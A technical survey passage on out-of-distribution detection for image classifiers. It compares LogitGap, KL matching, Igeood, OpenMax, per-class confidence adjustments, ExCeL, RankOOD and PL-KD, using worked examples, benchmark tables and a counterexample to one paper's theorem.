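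GEN's lead over other output-based scores doesn't hold on smaller problems. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores, including GEN and several other entropies, on networks trained on CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet photos. GEN and MSP were among the best at detecting misclassified ID images, but other scores were mostly better at detecting OOD images. With VGG-13 networks, energy and MaxLogit usually did best on near-OOD data. As the data got farther from the training distribution, scores that use the features joined or replaced them at the top. With fine-tuned vision transformers, scores that measure how badly a few principal components reconstruct the features often did best. These results fit the idea that entropy mainly measures doubt about the label.

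### LogitGap

Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose a simpler way to use the other classes. Their score, LogitGap, is the average gap between the top logit and the rest:

S(x) = Σ (z_max − z_j) / (C − 1)

LogitGap is the sum of gaps G from the discussion of ODIN, divided by C − 1. For the ten-class examples there, it is 10 with one strong class, 8.9 with two strong classes and 2 with one weak class.

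In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the top logit averaged 9.02 on CIFAR-10 photos and 5.51 on out-of-distribution images of house numbers. The other logits averaged −0.12 on the CIFAR-10 photos and 0.84 on the house numbers. LogitGap relies on this pattern and combines both differences in one score.

LogitGap is computed from logits but depends only on the softmax vector, because the gap between two logits equals the log of the ratio of their probabilities, and any offset shared by all the logits cancels. Liang and colleagues argue that working with logits preserves information that softmax discards. Their example is two logit vectors, (0.5596, −0.9808, −0.9808) and (0.9783, −0.6311, −0.4976), that both have an MSP of 0.70. But the vectors' LogitGap scores are also nearly equal, at 1.540 and 1.543.

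As with GEN, the least likely classes add noise, so the full method averages the gaps over the top N logits only. Ideally, N would maximize the difference between the average scores of ID and OOD images. The top logit doesn't depend on N, so this amounts to maximizing the difference between the average second-to-Nth logits of the two groups. To avoid needing OOD data, the method creates synthetic outliers:

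1. Take 100 ID images and compute their feature vectors.
2. Mix the features of images from different classes, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and for datasets with many classes add random noise.
3. Compute the logits of these mixtures, and pick the N for which their second-to-Nth logits exceed those of the ID images by the most.

For ImageNet, this gave N = 88. Using real OOD images instead gave values of N from 90 to 110 and changed FPR95 by at most 0.35 percentage points. Setting N to 20% of the number of classes worked nearly as well.

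Most of the tests use CLIP, which can classify images without training on the particular classes. It compares the image with a text naming each class, and the similarities serve as logits. The table gives FPR95 followed by AUROC, averaged over several OOD datasets.

| Classifier and OOD data | MSP | MaxLogit | LogitGap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, ImageNet classes, unknown objects | 78.83% / 77.15% | 77.47% / 76.96% | 74.92% / 79.41% |
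| CLIP ViT-B/16, ImageNet classes, far-OOD | 43.67% / 90.74% | 64.86% / 83.75% | 41.09% / 91.08% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, ImageNet classes, unknown objects | 70.59% / 80.77% | 72.95% / 79.95% | 64.56% / 83.42% |
| ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 | 37.17% / 89.83% | 48.23% / 89.90% | 34.91% / 90.62% |
| ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 | 57.40% / 78.60% | 56.31% / 80.14% | 55.42% / 80.28% |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 49.06% / 84.62% | 50.05% / 84.33% | 47.60% / 84.65% |

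LogitGap comes first in every row, but its lead on the conventional classifiers is small. On ImageNet its AUROC is only 0.03 percentage points above MSP's. GEN, also tested on the CIFAR-10 network, had a slightly higher AUROC than MSP (90.30%) but a worse FPR95 (41.04%).

Using several competitors is important. With CLIP ViT-B/16 and unknown objects, the difference between the top two probabilities alone had an AUROC of 67.91%, far below MSP.

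### A theorem about high temperatures

Liang and colleagues also give a proof that LogitGap never has a higher false positive rate than MSP if the softmax temperature T is above 2(C − 1), which is 1,998 for 1,000 classes. The proof assumes logits between −1 and 1, like CLIP's similarities, and covers the version of LogitGap that uses all the classes.

The paper defines the false positive rate in two conflicting ways. The text accompanying the theorem describes it as the chance of flagging an ID input, but the formulas give the chance of accepting an OOD input. The experiments define FPR95 in the second way, so this is presumably the intended meaning.

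At such temperatures, MSP and LogitGap rank inputs almost identically. As with ODIN, MSP is then close to 1 / (C − G/T), which rises with G, as LogitGap does. With 1,000 classes, T = 1,998 and logits between −1 and 1, the terms this approximation leaves out change the effective value of G by at most 0.05%. Two inputs can swap places only if their LogitGap scores differ by less than that. Even if the theorem were true, we could infer almost nothing from it about MSP at T = 1, the usual setting for conventional classifiers.

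The theorem is also false as stated. One counterexample has three classes and T = 5, above the required 4. Every ID input has the logits (1, 0, 0), and every OOD input has (1, 0.9, −1). LogitGap is 1 for the ID inputs and 1.05 for the OOD inputs, so any threshold that accepts the ID inputs also accepts the OOD inputs. MSP is 0.3792 for the ID inputs and 0.3773 for the OOD inputs, so it separates them perfectly.

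The proof goes wrong by replacing each input's LogitGap with its largest possible value. For any threshold that an input could reach, this shows only that the false positive rate is at most 100%. A later step requires T to exceed 2(C − 1) times a factor greater than 1, so T > 2(C − 1) is necessary for the argument but not sufficient.

The approximation helps explain the CLIP results, because CLIP's similarities differ so little that even T = 1 is a high temperature for them. On the three datasets of unknown objects, LogitGap with nearly all 1,000 classes had almost the same FPR95 as MSP (79.65%, 75.90% and 81.04%, against 79.67%, 75.85% and 80.98%). LogitGap's advantage on these datasets therefore comes almost entirely from leaving out the classes with the lowest logits. On ImageNet-O, the second of the three, its FPR95 fell to 71.85% with about 95 classes but rose to 81.80% with only a few.

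But cutting the tail can't fully explain LogitGap's advantage. In a test on environmental sounds with 25 known classes, LogitGap had an FPR95 of 17.50%, GEN 24.10% and MSP 26.40%. Restricting MSP to the top five classes, as LogitGap does, made it slightly worse, at 27.90%. At a high temperature, the restricted MSP should have matched LogitGap, so the softmax in that test was probably much sharper than a high temperature would produce.

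## Comparing the softmax vector with a template for each class

Entropy, GEN and LogitGap give the same score to vector A, from a dog photo with wolf as the runner-up, and vector B, from a dog photo with truck as the runner-up, because both contain the same four probabilities. To separate them, a detector needs information about which confusions are normal for dogs. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed such a detector, KL matching, in the supplement to their MaxLogit paper. They had noticed that a classifier is usually confident on some classes and not on others, so the typical softmax vector differs from class to class.

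### KL matching step by step

The setup needs held-out ID images, but not their labels:

1. Run the classifier on the held-out images and keep the softmax vectors.
2. Group the vectors by predicted class.
3. Average the vectors in each group. The average for class k is its template d_k, a list of C probabilities that add up to 1.

For a new image with softmax vector p, the detector computes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from every template and keeps the smallest:

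KL(p ‖ d_k) = Σ p_c log(p_c / d_k,c)

S(x) = −min_k KL(p ‖ d_k)

The divergence is 0 if p equals the template, and large when p puts a lot of probability on a class that has very little in the template.

With C classes there are C templates of C entries each. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the templates contain a million numbers and take up 4 MB. Comparing an image with all of them takes about a million multiplications, far fewer than the billions a ResNet-50 uses to classify it. But *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Gebhardt and colleagues, 2023) points out that the memory and computation grow with the square of the number of classes and become impractical with tens of thousands. At 50,000 classes, the templates would take up 10 GB.

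To avoid storing templates, Yang and colleagues train a small network to predict the values of a layer inside the classifier from the softmax vector alone. They expect it to predict some large values for familiar softmax vectors and values near zero for combinations absent from its training data. Their method had an average AUROC of 84.2% with ImageNet as ID data, compared with 82.4% for the best earlier method they tested. However, it needs an extra trained layer and a softmax that treats classes in groups. With an ordinary softmax, AUROC was 78.4%.

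Implementations of KL matching differ. *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.klmatching*, from the pytorch-ood library of OOD detectors, groups the held-out vectors by true label, so the dog template also includes dogs that the classifier took for wolves. It appears to compare a new image only with the template of its predicted class, which saves computation. It raises an error if that class has no template, which happens when the held-out data contain no example of the class.

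### How a template separates A from B

Suppose the dog template is (0.80, 0.17, 0.02, 0.01) for dog, wolf, cat and truck. With natural logarithms, the divergences are

KL(A ‖ dog) = 0.60 ln(0.60/0.80) + 0.35 ln(0.35/0.17) + 0.04 ln(0.04/0.02) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.01) = 0.11

KL(B ‖ dog) = 0.60 ln(0.60/0.80) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.17) + 0.04 ln(0.04/0.02) + 0.35 ln(0.35/0.01) = 1.07

B's score is almost ten times as high, and the truck term alone contributes 1.24. The image's truck probability is 35 times the average for dog images.

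Suppose a photo clearly shows a dog and has the softmax vector (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). Its divergence is 0.15, so KL matching gives it a higher out-of-distribution score than A, which could be a dog or a wolf.

### Why certainty counts against an image

The divergence splits into two parts. Let m be the image's probability for the predicted class and a the template's entry for that class. Then

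KL = m ln(m/a) + (1 − m) ln((1 − m)/(1 − a)) + (1 − m) R

The first two terms compare only the confidence. R compares how the image and the template divide the rest among the other classes. (It is the KL divergence between the two sets of non-target probabilities, after rescaling each set to add up to 1.)

| Image | Confidence part | Other classes, (1 − m) R | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (wolf second) | 0.105 | 0.003 | 0.108 |
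| B (truck second) | 0.105 | 0.967 | 1.071 |
| Very confident dog | 0.130 | 0.022 | 0.152 |

The confidence part is zero only if m equals a, and it grows as m moves above or below a. An image with a dog probability of 1 gets −ln 0.80 = 0.22, exactly the same as an image with a dog probability of 0.50 and the rest split among wolf, cat and truck in the usual proportions.

This matters more when few dog photos have a dog probability near the average of 0.80. For example, if 60% of dog photos have a dog probability of 0.97 and the other 40% have 0.545, the average is 0.80, but no photo is near it. An OOD image with a dog probability of 0.80 would then match the dog template more closely than any real dog photo does.

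The factor 1 − m causes another problem. If an image has a dog probability of 0.99, giving the entire remaining 1% to truck adds only about 0.03 to the divergence. So when a classifier is nearly always confident, KL matching mostly measures how far the confidence is from the class average, and the template's information about other classes barely affects the score.

The penalty for certainty has a simple algebraic source:

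KL(p ‖ d) = −Σ p_c ln d_c − H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of the softmax vector. KL matching subtracts entropy, so it gives uncertain images a discount. Without that term, each class has a fixed price per unit of probability. For a predicted dog these prices are 0.22 for dog, 1.77 for wolf, 3.91 for cat and 4.61 for truck. The very confident dog then costs 0.32, A costs 0.96 and B costs 1.92, which is the sensible order. This is arithmetic on one example, though, and anyone who wants to use the score should test it first. Swapping the two arguments of the divergence would make matters worse, because KL(d ‖ p) goes to infinity as any entry of p approaches zero. Methods that look only at the ranking of the other classes avoid the penalty too, since they ignore confidence.

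### Igeood and the Fisher–Rao distance

Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022), in *IGEOOD*, replace the KL divergence with the Fisher–Rao distance:

d(p, q) = 2 arccos(Σ √(p_c q_c))

The square roots of the probabilities in a softmax vector form a vector of length 1, so each softmax vector corresponds to a point on a sphere. For two softmax vectors, the sum of the products of these square roots is the cosine of the angle between their points, and the Fisher–Rao distance is twice that angle. This distance is symmetric and never exceeds π, whereas the KL divergence has no upper limit.

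The reference points also differ from KL matching's templates. For each class, Gomes and colleagues search for the logit vector whose softmax has the smallest average Fisher–Rao distance to the softmax vectors of the training images labeled with that class. They apply a temperature to the softmax.

For simplicity, this example uses temperature 1 and the dog template as Igeood's reference point. A is at a distance of 0.45 from the template and B is at 1.21, so the Fisher–Rao distance also breaks the tie. But the image classified very confidently as a dog is at 0.66, again farther than A, and an image with a dog probability of 1 would be at 0.93.

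Igeood adds up the distances to all the classes instead of taking the smallest. Gomes and colleagues found the sum slightly better for OOD detection, and suggest that it uses additional information from the other logits. Summing also reverses the meaning of the score, so Igeood flags images with a small sum. An image classified with high confidence is close to one reference point and very far from all the others, so its sum is large, while an image with evenly spread probabilities is moderately far from all of them and has a smaller sum.

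Suppose the other templates are (0.17, 0.80, 0.02, 0.01) for wolf, (0.03, 0.02, 0.94, 0.01) for cat and (0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.97) for truck.

| Image | Distance to the nearest template (lower is more ID-like) | Sum of all four distances (higher is more ID-like) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A (wolf second) | 0.45 | 6.31 |
| B (truck second) | 1.21 | 7.25 |
| Very confident dog | 0.66 | 7.96 |
| Equal probabilities | 1.37 | 6.10 |

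The sum correctly ranks the very confident dog as most ID-like, but it ranks B above A. A's sum is lower because A is close to two templates, dog and wolf. If the templates were exactly one-hot, A and B would tie, because the sum wouldn't depend on which class has which probability. So summing removes the penalty for certainty, but it also loses the comparison that made templates attractive.

Gomes and colleagues describe the softmax version as competitive with other methods that don't use the network's internals. Their largest reported improvement comes from a version that combines the logits with features from several layers. At a 95% acceptance rate, this version detected 11.2% more OOD inputs than the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues when tuned on OOD data, and 2.5% more when tuned on adversarial images.

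### OpenMax, an earlier version in logit space

Bendale and Boult introduced OpenMax in 2016, before KL matching. OpenMax's template for each class is the average logit vector of that class's correctly classified training images. For a new image, OpenMax measures the distance from the image's logits to each class average. It calculates how extreme each distance is with a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, fitted to the largest distances among the training images. The more extreme the distance, the more OpenMax moves from that class's logit to the logit of an extra class called "unknown". A softmax over all C + 1 classes then produces a probability that the image is unknown.

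Since OpenMax compares logits, it can use the common offset that softmax cancels. If all of an image's logits are unusually low, its softmax vector may match a template perfectly, but its logit vector will still be far from the class average.

### When the templates are almost one-hot

In *Explorations of the Softmax Space*, Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde (2025) use Euclidean distance. Their template for each class, or centroid, is the average softmax vector of all correctly classified training images in that class. They tested a small convolutional network on MNIST digits and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10.

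The ten centroids of the digit network were between 1.368 and 1.402 apart, with a mean of 1.389. The largest possible distance between two softmax vectors is √2, or about 1.414, when both are one-hot for different classes. If the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other classes, a distance of 1.389 means the average digit has a probability of about 0.98 for its own class.

Templates like these contain little information about typical confusions. The squared Euclidean distance from a softmax vector to the one-hot vector of its predicted class is

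1 − 2 · MSP + Σ p_c²

Euclidean distance to a one-hot template ignores which of the other classes get the remaining probability, so A and B are equally far from a one-hot dog template. With real centroids the two distances differ slightly, but most of each distance comes from the confidence and from how the remaining probability is spread. KL divergence can still pick up small differences between template entries because it compares ratios. A truck entry of 0.0001 and a wolf entry of 0.01 differ by a factor of 100, but the absolute difference is only 0.0099, which has little effect on a Euclidean distance.

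The distances do change for unfamiliar inputs. The table shows how many images Sikar and colleagues' digit network would reject at two distance thresholds. The digits in the second row and the letters come from a different handwriting dataset.

| Images | Rejected at 0.3 | Rejected at 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST training digits | 2.8% | 8.2% |
| Digits from another dataset | 14.0% | 32.2% |
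| Handwritten letters | 32.8% | 61.3% |
| CIFAR-10 photos, converted to the MNIST format | 72.8% | 97.0% |

Even the strict threshold accepts almost 40% of the letters. One lowercase z was 0.009 from the centroid for 2. The network has no class for z, and nothing in its softmax vector shows that the image isn't a 2. The strict threshold also rejects almost a third of the digits from the other dataset, although these have correct labels. Since the first row shows training images, the method might reject new MNIST digits more often.

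Sikar and colleagues don't compare their distance with a threshold on MSP. Their centroids are so close to one-hot that this comparison is needed to show whether the centroids add anything.

### KL matching in benchmarks

Hendrycks and colleagues tested KL matching against MSP and MaxLogit with ImageNet and Places365 classifiers. The table gives AUROC.

| Classifier trained on | OOD inputs | MSP | MaxLogit | KL matching |
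| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | Computer-generated blobs | 80% | 79% | 99% |
| ImageNet | Textures | 80% | 87% | 85% |
| ImageNet | LSUN scenes | 75% | 77% | 79% |
| ImageNet | Places365 scenes | 79% | 83% | 79% |
| ImageNet | Average of six datasets | 85.2% | 87.2% | 88.7% |
| Places365 | Textures | 65% | 79% | 79% |
| Places365 | Unknown types of scene | 61% | 64% | 65% |
| Places365 | Average of five datasets | 76.0% | 85.8% | 85.8% |

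KL matching has the best average on ImageNet, but only because of the blobs. Without them, MaxLogit would lead by about 2 percentage points. The two are tied on Places365. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that the methods perform similarly and preferred MaxLogit because it needs no held-out data.

On Places365 scenes with the ImageNet classifier, KL matching did worse than MSP and MaxLogit by one measure and better by another. When set to catch 95% of the scenes, it flagged 72% of the ID images, compared with 64% for MSP and 59% for MaxLogit. But its area under the precision-recall curve was 46%, against 27% for MSP and 32% for MaxLogit. Precision is the share of flagged images that are OOD, and the curve tracks it as the detector catches more of the OOD images. So the images with the largest divergences were more often OOD than the images that MSP and MaxLogit ranked as most likely OOD,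 while other OOD images got very low divergences. The example with A and B suggests that this happens because an odd combination of classes produces a very large divergence, but an OOD image whose softmax vector closely matches a template gets almost none.

Zhang and colleagues later included KL matching in OpenOOD v1.5, with less favorable results. These are AUROC values again.

| ID data | OOD data | MSP | MaxLogit | OpenMax | KL matching |
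| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | near | 88.03% | 87.52% | 87.62% | 79.19% |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 90.73% | 91.10% | 89.62% | 82.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 80.27% | 81.05% | 76.41% | 76.56% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | near | 83.34% | 82.90% | 80.27% | 80.76% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | far | 90.13% | 91.11% | 90.20% | 88.53% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | near | 76.02% | 76.46% | 74.77% | 76.64% |
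| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | far | 85.23% | 89.57% | 89.26% | 87.60% |

On far-OOD data for CIFAR-100, KL matching reached 76.24%, MSP 77.76% and OpenMax 79.48%.

KL matching is more than 8 percentage points behind MSP on CIFAR-10 and slightly ahead of it on the full ImageNet. The penalty for certainty could explain this. The CIFAR-10 network labels 95% of its test images correctly, so most of its softmax vectors are probably close to one-hot, and the templates would then add little information. A classifier with 1,000 classes often confuses similar ones, which gives KL matching more typical confusions to compare with. But the four ID datasets also differ in image size, network and accuracy, so the number of classes may not be the reason. Even on the full ImageNet, KL matching leads MaxLogit by only 0.18 points on near-OOD data and trails it by about 2 points on far-OOD data.

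A recent test on very hard OOD images is similarly mixed. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, collected 655 images from ImageNet's own validation set that turned out to show none of the 1,000 classes. They ran 21 detectors on eight networks. KL matching had a higher AUROC than MSP on four of the networks and a lower one on the other four. Averaged over all eight, the results are:

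| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 74.0% | 78.4% |
| MaxLogit | 74.3% | 73.9% |
| KL matching | 74.7% | 79.9% |

KL matching compared best with MSP on EVA02, the most accurate network, where its AUROC was 80.1% against MSP's 74.4%. But even there its FPR95 was worse (75.4% against 70.5%). In the precision-recall results, KL matching's strength had been picking out OOD images while raising few false alarms, but it was not especially good at this in this test.

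Using the same images for the templates and the ID test set can bias a test of KL matching. If an image is one of n averaged into a template, each entry of the template is at least 1/n of the corresponding entry in the image's softmax vector. The image's divergence from that template therefore can't exceed ln n, however unusual the image is, while OOD images have no such limit. For ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 images per class, the limit is about 3.9. Tests often take their ID images from this set, so the templates should be made from separate images.

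### Correcting each class with a single number

Much of the difference between classes is in the classifier's usual level of confidence, which one number per class can correct. In *A Simple Adjustment Improves Out-of-Distribution Detection for Any Classifier*, Tkachenko, Mueller and Northcutt give the example of an ImageNet classifier that is overconfident about bananas and underconfident about ten similar-looking kinds of lizard.

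They compute c_k, the average probability that the classifier gives class k on training images labeled k. For a new image, they adjust every probability:

p̃_k = (p_k − c_k + c_max) / Z

Here c_max is the largest of the averages, which keeps the results from being negative, and Z makes them sum to 1. MSP or entropy then takes p̃ as input instead of p.

Z is the same for every image, so adjusted MSP ranks images by the largest value of p_k − c_k. Suppose the average c_k is 0.97 for bananas and 0.45 for one kind of lizard. An image with a lizard probability of 0.60 scores 0.15, and one with a banana probability of 0.80 scores −0.17. Plain MSP would rank the banana image as more ID-like, but adjusted MSP ranks the lizard image higher because its probability is above the average for its class, while the banana image's is below.

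Tkachenko and colleagues tested the adjustment with Swin Transformers, pairing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 and MNIST with Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They repeated the tests with unbalanced training sets, such as one where four of the ten classes made up 88% of the images. They report a clear gain in AUROC for many of the dataset pairs, but not all.

The adjustment has some weaknesses:

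- It can't separate A from B by MSP. Both have a dog probability of 0.60, which is 0.20 below the average, and the runner-up plays no part.
- A very hard class can interfere. If some class has an average of only 0.10, every image scores at least −0.10 through that class, even with a probability of zero for it. The banana photo above would then get −0.10 instead of −0.17.
- The averages come from training images. If the network has memorized these, nearly all the averages are close to 1, and subtracting them changes almost nothing. Held-out images with labels would avoid this.

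Another option is to keep the same score and set a separate threshold for each predicted class, so that the detector accepts 95% of the held-out images in every class. This works with any score and requires storing only C numbers. With a single threshold, false alarms can be very unevenly distributed across classes. A detector that flags 5% of ID images overall might flag 9.5% of the lizards and 0.5% of the bananas, if both are equally common.

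However, equal false-alarm rates don't necessarily catch the most OOD images. If most OOD images are classified as lizards, lowering the threshold for lizards lets many of them through. Class-specific thresholds are easier to justify as a way to treat the known classes alike than as a way to catch more OOD images.

### Too few images per class

Every method in this section splits the held-out data by class, which leaves few images for each estimate. This affects thresholds most because they depend on the lowest scores. With 100 held-out images in a class, a 5% cutoff depends on about five of them.

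Suppose the threshold is the sixth-lowest of the 100 scores, so that five images fall below it. There is then a 95% probability that the detector will flag between 2.2% and 11.3% of new images from the same source. With 1,000 images and 50 below the threshold, the range is 3.8% to 6.5%. Pooling ten classes of 100 images each therefore makes the overall rate much more reliable, but doesn't control the rate in each class.

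In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues set aside 1,000 ID validation images for CIFAR-10 (100 per class) and 5,000 for ImageNet (five per class). Five images are too few to set a 5% cutoff for a class. Even with the threshold at the lowest of the five scores, the detector will flag about 17% of new ID images on average.

Sikar and colleagues propose setting the threshold for each class at the smallest distance from its centroid at which the network made a mistake, so that every closer prediction was correct on the training data. This rule is even more fragile, because a single confident error or wrongly labeled image determines the threshold for the whole class.

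Averages are more stable than cutoffs, but KL matching depends on the logarithms of the smallest template entries, which are the hardest to estimate. Suppose the truck entry of 0.01 in the dog template comes mostly from two dog photos out of 100, each with a truck probability of 0.4. Without those two photos in the held-out set, the entry would be about 0.002, and B's divergence would rise from 1.07 to roughly 1.6. An entry of zero would make the divergence infinite for any image with a nonzero probability for that class.

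Adding a small constant to every template entry prevents infinite values. For thresholds, a builder can group similar classes or move each class's threshold partway toward the overall one. Both methods reduce random error but make the correction less accurate for classes that really are different.

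## Checking the order of the classes that were not predicted

Suppose a classifier labels a photo "dog" with near certainty. For most photos of real dogs, the next most probable classes are wolf and coyote. If they are truck and bottle instead, the photo is suspect despite the high confidence. KL matching can miss such a photo, because the other classes hardly affect its score when confidence is high. A detector that uses only the order of the classes doesn't have this problem. It gives (0.60, 0.35, 0.04, 0.01) and (0.990, 0.007, 0.002, 0.001) the same score, since the order is dog, wolf, cat, truck in both.

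The order also doesn't show how close the classes' probabilities were. With 100 classes, most are unrelated to the photo, and which of them comes 60th and which 61st is largely chance. A useful score has to be based on the reliable parts of the order.

### ExCeL: how often each class takes each rank

For each class k, *ExCeL* (Karunanayake, Seneviratne and Chawla, 2023) takes the training images that the network correctly labels k and sorts all C classes by logit for each image. It then records the share of these images in which each class takes each rank, which gives one C × C matrix for every k.

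The shares are noisy, so ExCeL replaces each one with a reward or a penalty. The cutoffs for these are multiples of 1/(C − 1), the share of images in which a class would take any given rank below the first if the order were random.

| Share of images in which the class took the rank | Points | Points with 100 classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| at least 5/(C − 1) | 10/(C − 1) | 0.101 |
| from 1/(C − 1) up to 5/(C − 1) | 1/(C − 1) | 0.010 |
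| above 0 but below 1/(C − 1) | −1/(C − 1) | −0.010 |
| 0 | −10/(C − 1) | −0.101 |

For a new image, the detector sorts the classes by logit, looks up the points for each class at its rank in the predicted class's matrix, and adds them up. The sum is the rank score R. ExCeL combines it with the maximum logit:

S(x) = 0.8 R + 0.2 z_max

With 100 classes, replacing a class that often held a certain rank with one that never did lowers S by 0.16, the same amount as a drop of 0.8 in the top logit.

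The classes follow their typical order only loosely. When a CIFAR-100 network predicted "elephant", "bear" appeared at each of the second, third and fourth ranks about 8% of the time. This is eight times the chance rate, but one unusual rank is still only weak evidence, so the score has to combine many ranks.

With C classes, the matrices contain C³ entries, which is a million for CIFAR-100 and a billion for the full ImageNet. The entries are also harder to estimate when there are more classes. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class and 1,000 possible ranks, so a class would take any given rank about once by chance. A count of zero is therefore almost no evidence that the class takes that rank less often than chance. Karunanayake and colleagues tested ExCeL on up to 200 classes.

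### ExCeL's results

The table compares ExCeL with the maximum logit alone. The CIFAR-10 figures come from *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95. (All the papers in this section use OpenOOD's software or protocol, so their FPR95 probably treats OOD inputs as positive, although they define it the other way round.)

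| ID data | OOD data | MaxLogit | ExCeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | near | 87.52% / 61.32% | 86.89% / 66.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 91.10% / 41.68% | 91.69% / 40.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 81.05% / 55.47% | 80.70% / 55.21% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 79.67% / 56.73% | 82.04% / 52.24% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | near | 82.90% / 59.76% | 82.40% / 57.90% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | far | 91.11% / 34.03% | 91.97% / 28.45% |

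The rank score helps with far-OOD images but slightly lowers AUROC on near-OOD images in all three cases. When Karunanayake and colleagues averaged over near- and far-OOD data, ExCeL tied for the best overall rank among 22 post-hoc detectors. It tied with relative Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-100 and with GEN on ImageNet-200.

The far-OOD gain is evidence that the order contains information. If the lower ranks were random for ID images, every entry below the first rank would get the same points, R would be constant, and ExCeL would rank images as MaxLogit does. The gain is smaller for near-OOD images because their orders are closer to those of ID images, as when the model labels a coyote "dog" and ranks wolf second.

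### RankOOD: training the network to keep the order

ExCeL leaves the network unchanged, and an ordinary network ranks its classes in a typical order only loosely. RankOOD trains a new network to follow such an order more strictly.

It starts from the rank counts of an ordinary classifier. Suppose 100 correctly labeled dog photos give these counts (they are from an example in the RankOOD paper, with names added to the classes):

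| Rank | Wolf | Cat | Truck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Third | 15 | 75 | 10 |
| Fourth | 5 | 15 | 80 |

The typical order for dogs is clearly dog, wolf, cat, truck. With more classes, one class may be the most common at several ranks, so RankOOD picks the order with the largest total count, using each class at most once. Denipitiyage and colleagues find this order with a general integer program, which took 24 minutes per class for 1,000 classes, and suggest a greedy shortcut that takes 0.2 seconds. Neither seems necessary, because this is the assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly in a time that grows with the cube of the number of classes.

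The new network then learns from both the label and the typical order. The order enters through the Plackett–Luce model, which turns a softmax vector into a probability for every possible order. It picks the first class according to the softmax probabilities, removes it, picks the next from the remaining classes, and so on. For the order dog, wolf, cat, truck, this gives

P = p_dog × p_wolf / (1 − p_dog) × p_cat / (p_cat + p_truck)

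For vector A, where wolf comes second after dog, P is 0.60 × 0.875 × 0.80 = 0.42. For vector B, where truck comes second, P is 0.60 × 0.025 × 0.103 = 0.0015. The order loss, −log P, is 0.87 for A and 6.48 for B, while the usual cross-entropy loss is 0.51 for both. RankOOD minimizes the cross-entropy plus a multiple of the order loss. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, it trains only on the first ten and last ten ranks because the middle of the order adds mostly noise.

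RankOOD training made the order more regular. When an ordinary CIFAR-10 network predicted "airplane" and the earlier ranks matched the typical order, the fourth rank also matched it 29% of the time. After this training, the corresponding probabilities for ID images were above 84%.

RankOOD also has its own score, which compares an image's class order and logits with reference values for the predicted class. Fitting the score's weights requires some OOD images. Most of the benefit comes from the training. With house numbers as OOD data for CIFAR-10, ordinary training and MSP gave an FPR95 of 24.2%. RankOOD training lowered this to about 15% with the same score, and switching to RankOOD's score lowered it further to 12.2%.

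| ID data | Near-OOD: MSP, ordinary training | Near-OOD: RankOOD | Far-OOD: MSP, ordinary training | Far-OOD: RankOOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.17% | 31.72% | 31.72% | 20.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.80% | 52.59% | 58.70% | 47.44% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 54.82% | 50.05% | 35.43% | 27.73% |

These FPR95 figures make RankOOD look somewhat better than it is, because its networks trained for 500 epochs (passes through the training data) on the CIFAR datasets and 300 on ImageNet-200, while the ordinary networks trained for 100.

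### The Afghan hound that became a terrier

RankOOD trains a network to learn the same class order for every image of a class. *Mining the Shadows* (Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong, using a photo of an Afghan hound from ImageNet-200. The table lists the five most likely classes for this photo according to each of three networks. The last network was trained with PL-KD, the paper's training method.

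| Training | Five most likely classes |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Afghan hound 0.43, German shepherd 0.30, llama 0.07, golden retriever 0.03, poodle 0.03 |
| RankOOD | Yorkshire terrier 0.13, white terrier 0.05, golden retriever 0.05, bloodhound 0.04, toy poodle 0.04 |
| PL-KD | Afghan hound 0.41, German shepherd 0.23, golden retriever 0.06, llama 0.06, poodle 0.03 |

The RankOOD network gets the label wrong and then lists the other classes in the typical order for a Yorkshire terrier. German shepherd and llama, which the ordinary network ranked second and third for this dog, drop out of the top five. The low confidence also causes the detector to flag the photo as OOD, although it is ID.

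A typical order averages over hundreds of images, which removes noise but also real differences between them. If one Afghan hound looks like a German shepherd, training the model to match the average Afghan hound's order on that photo discourages it from reflecting the resemblance.

### Self-distillation and PL-KD

Self-distillation gives each image its own target. An ordinary network, the teacher, first learns from the labels. A second network of the same design, the student, then learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for every training image, usually in combination with the labels. Its loss is

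−Σ p_c(teacher) log p_c(student)

The student can learn from the teacher's small probabilities which other classes an image resembles, which it can't learn from the label. But the loss weights each class by the teacher's probability for it, so the order of the unlikely classes has little effect on the loss.

PL-KD, short for Plackett–Luce knowledge distillation, gives those classes more weight. For each image, it draws one order at random from the teacher's Plackett–Luce model and then works down that order:

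1. Compare the student's probabilities with the teacher's over all classes, as in self-distillation.
2. Remove the first class in the order, rescale both sets of probabilities to add up to 1, and compare them again.
3. Repeat until no classes are left, and add up the losses.

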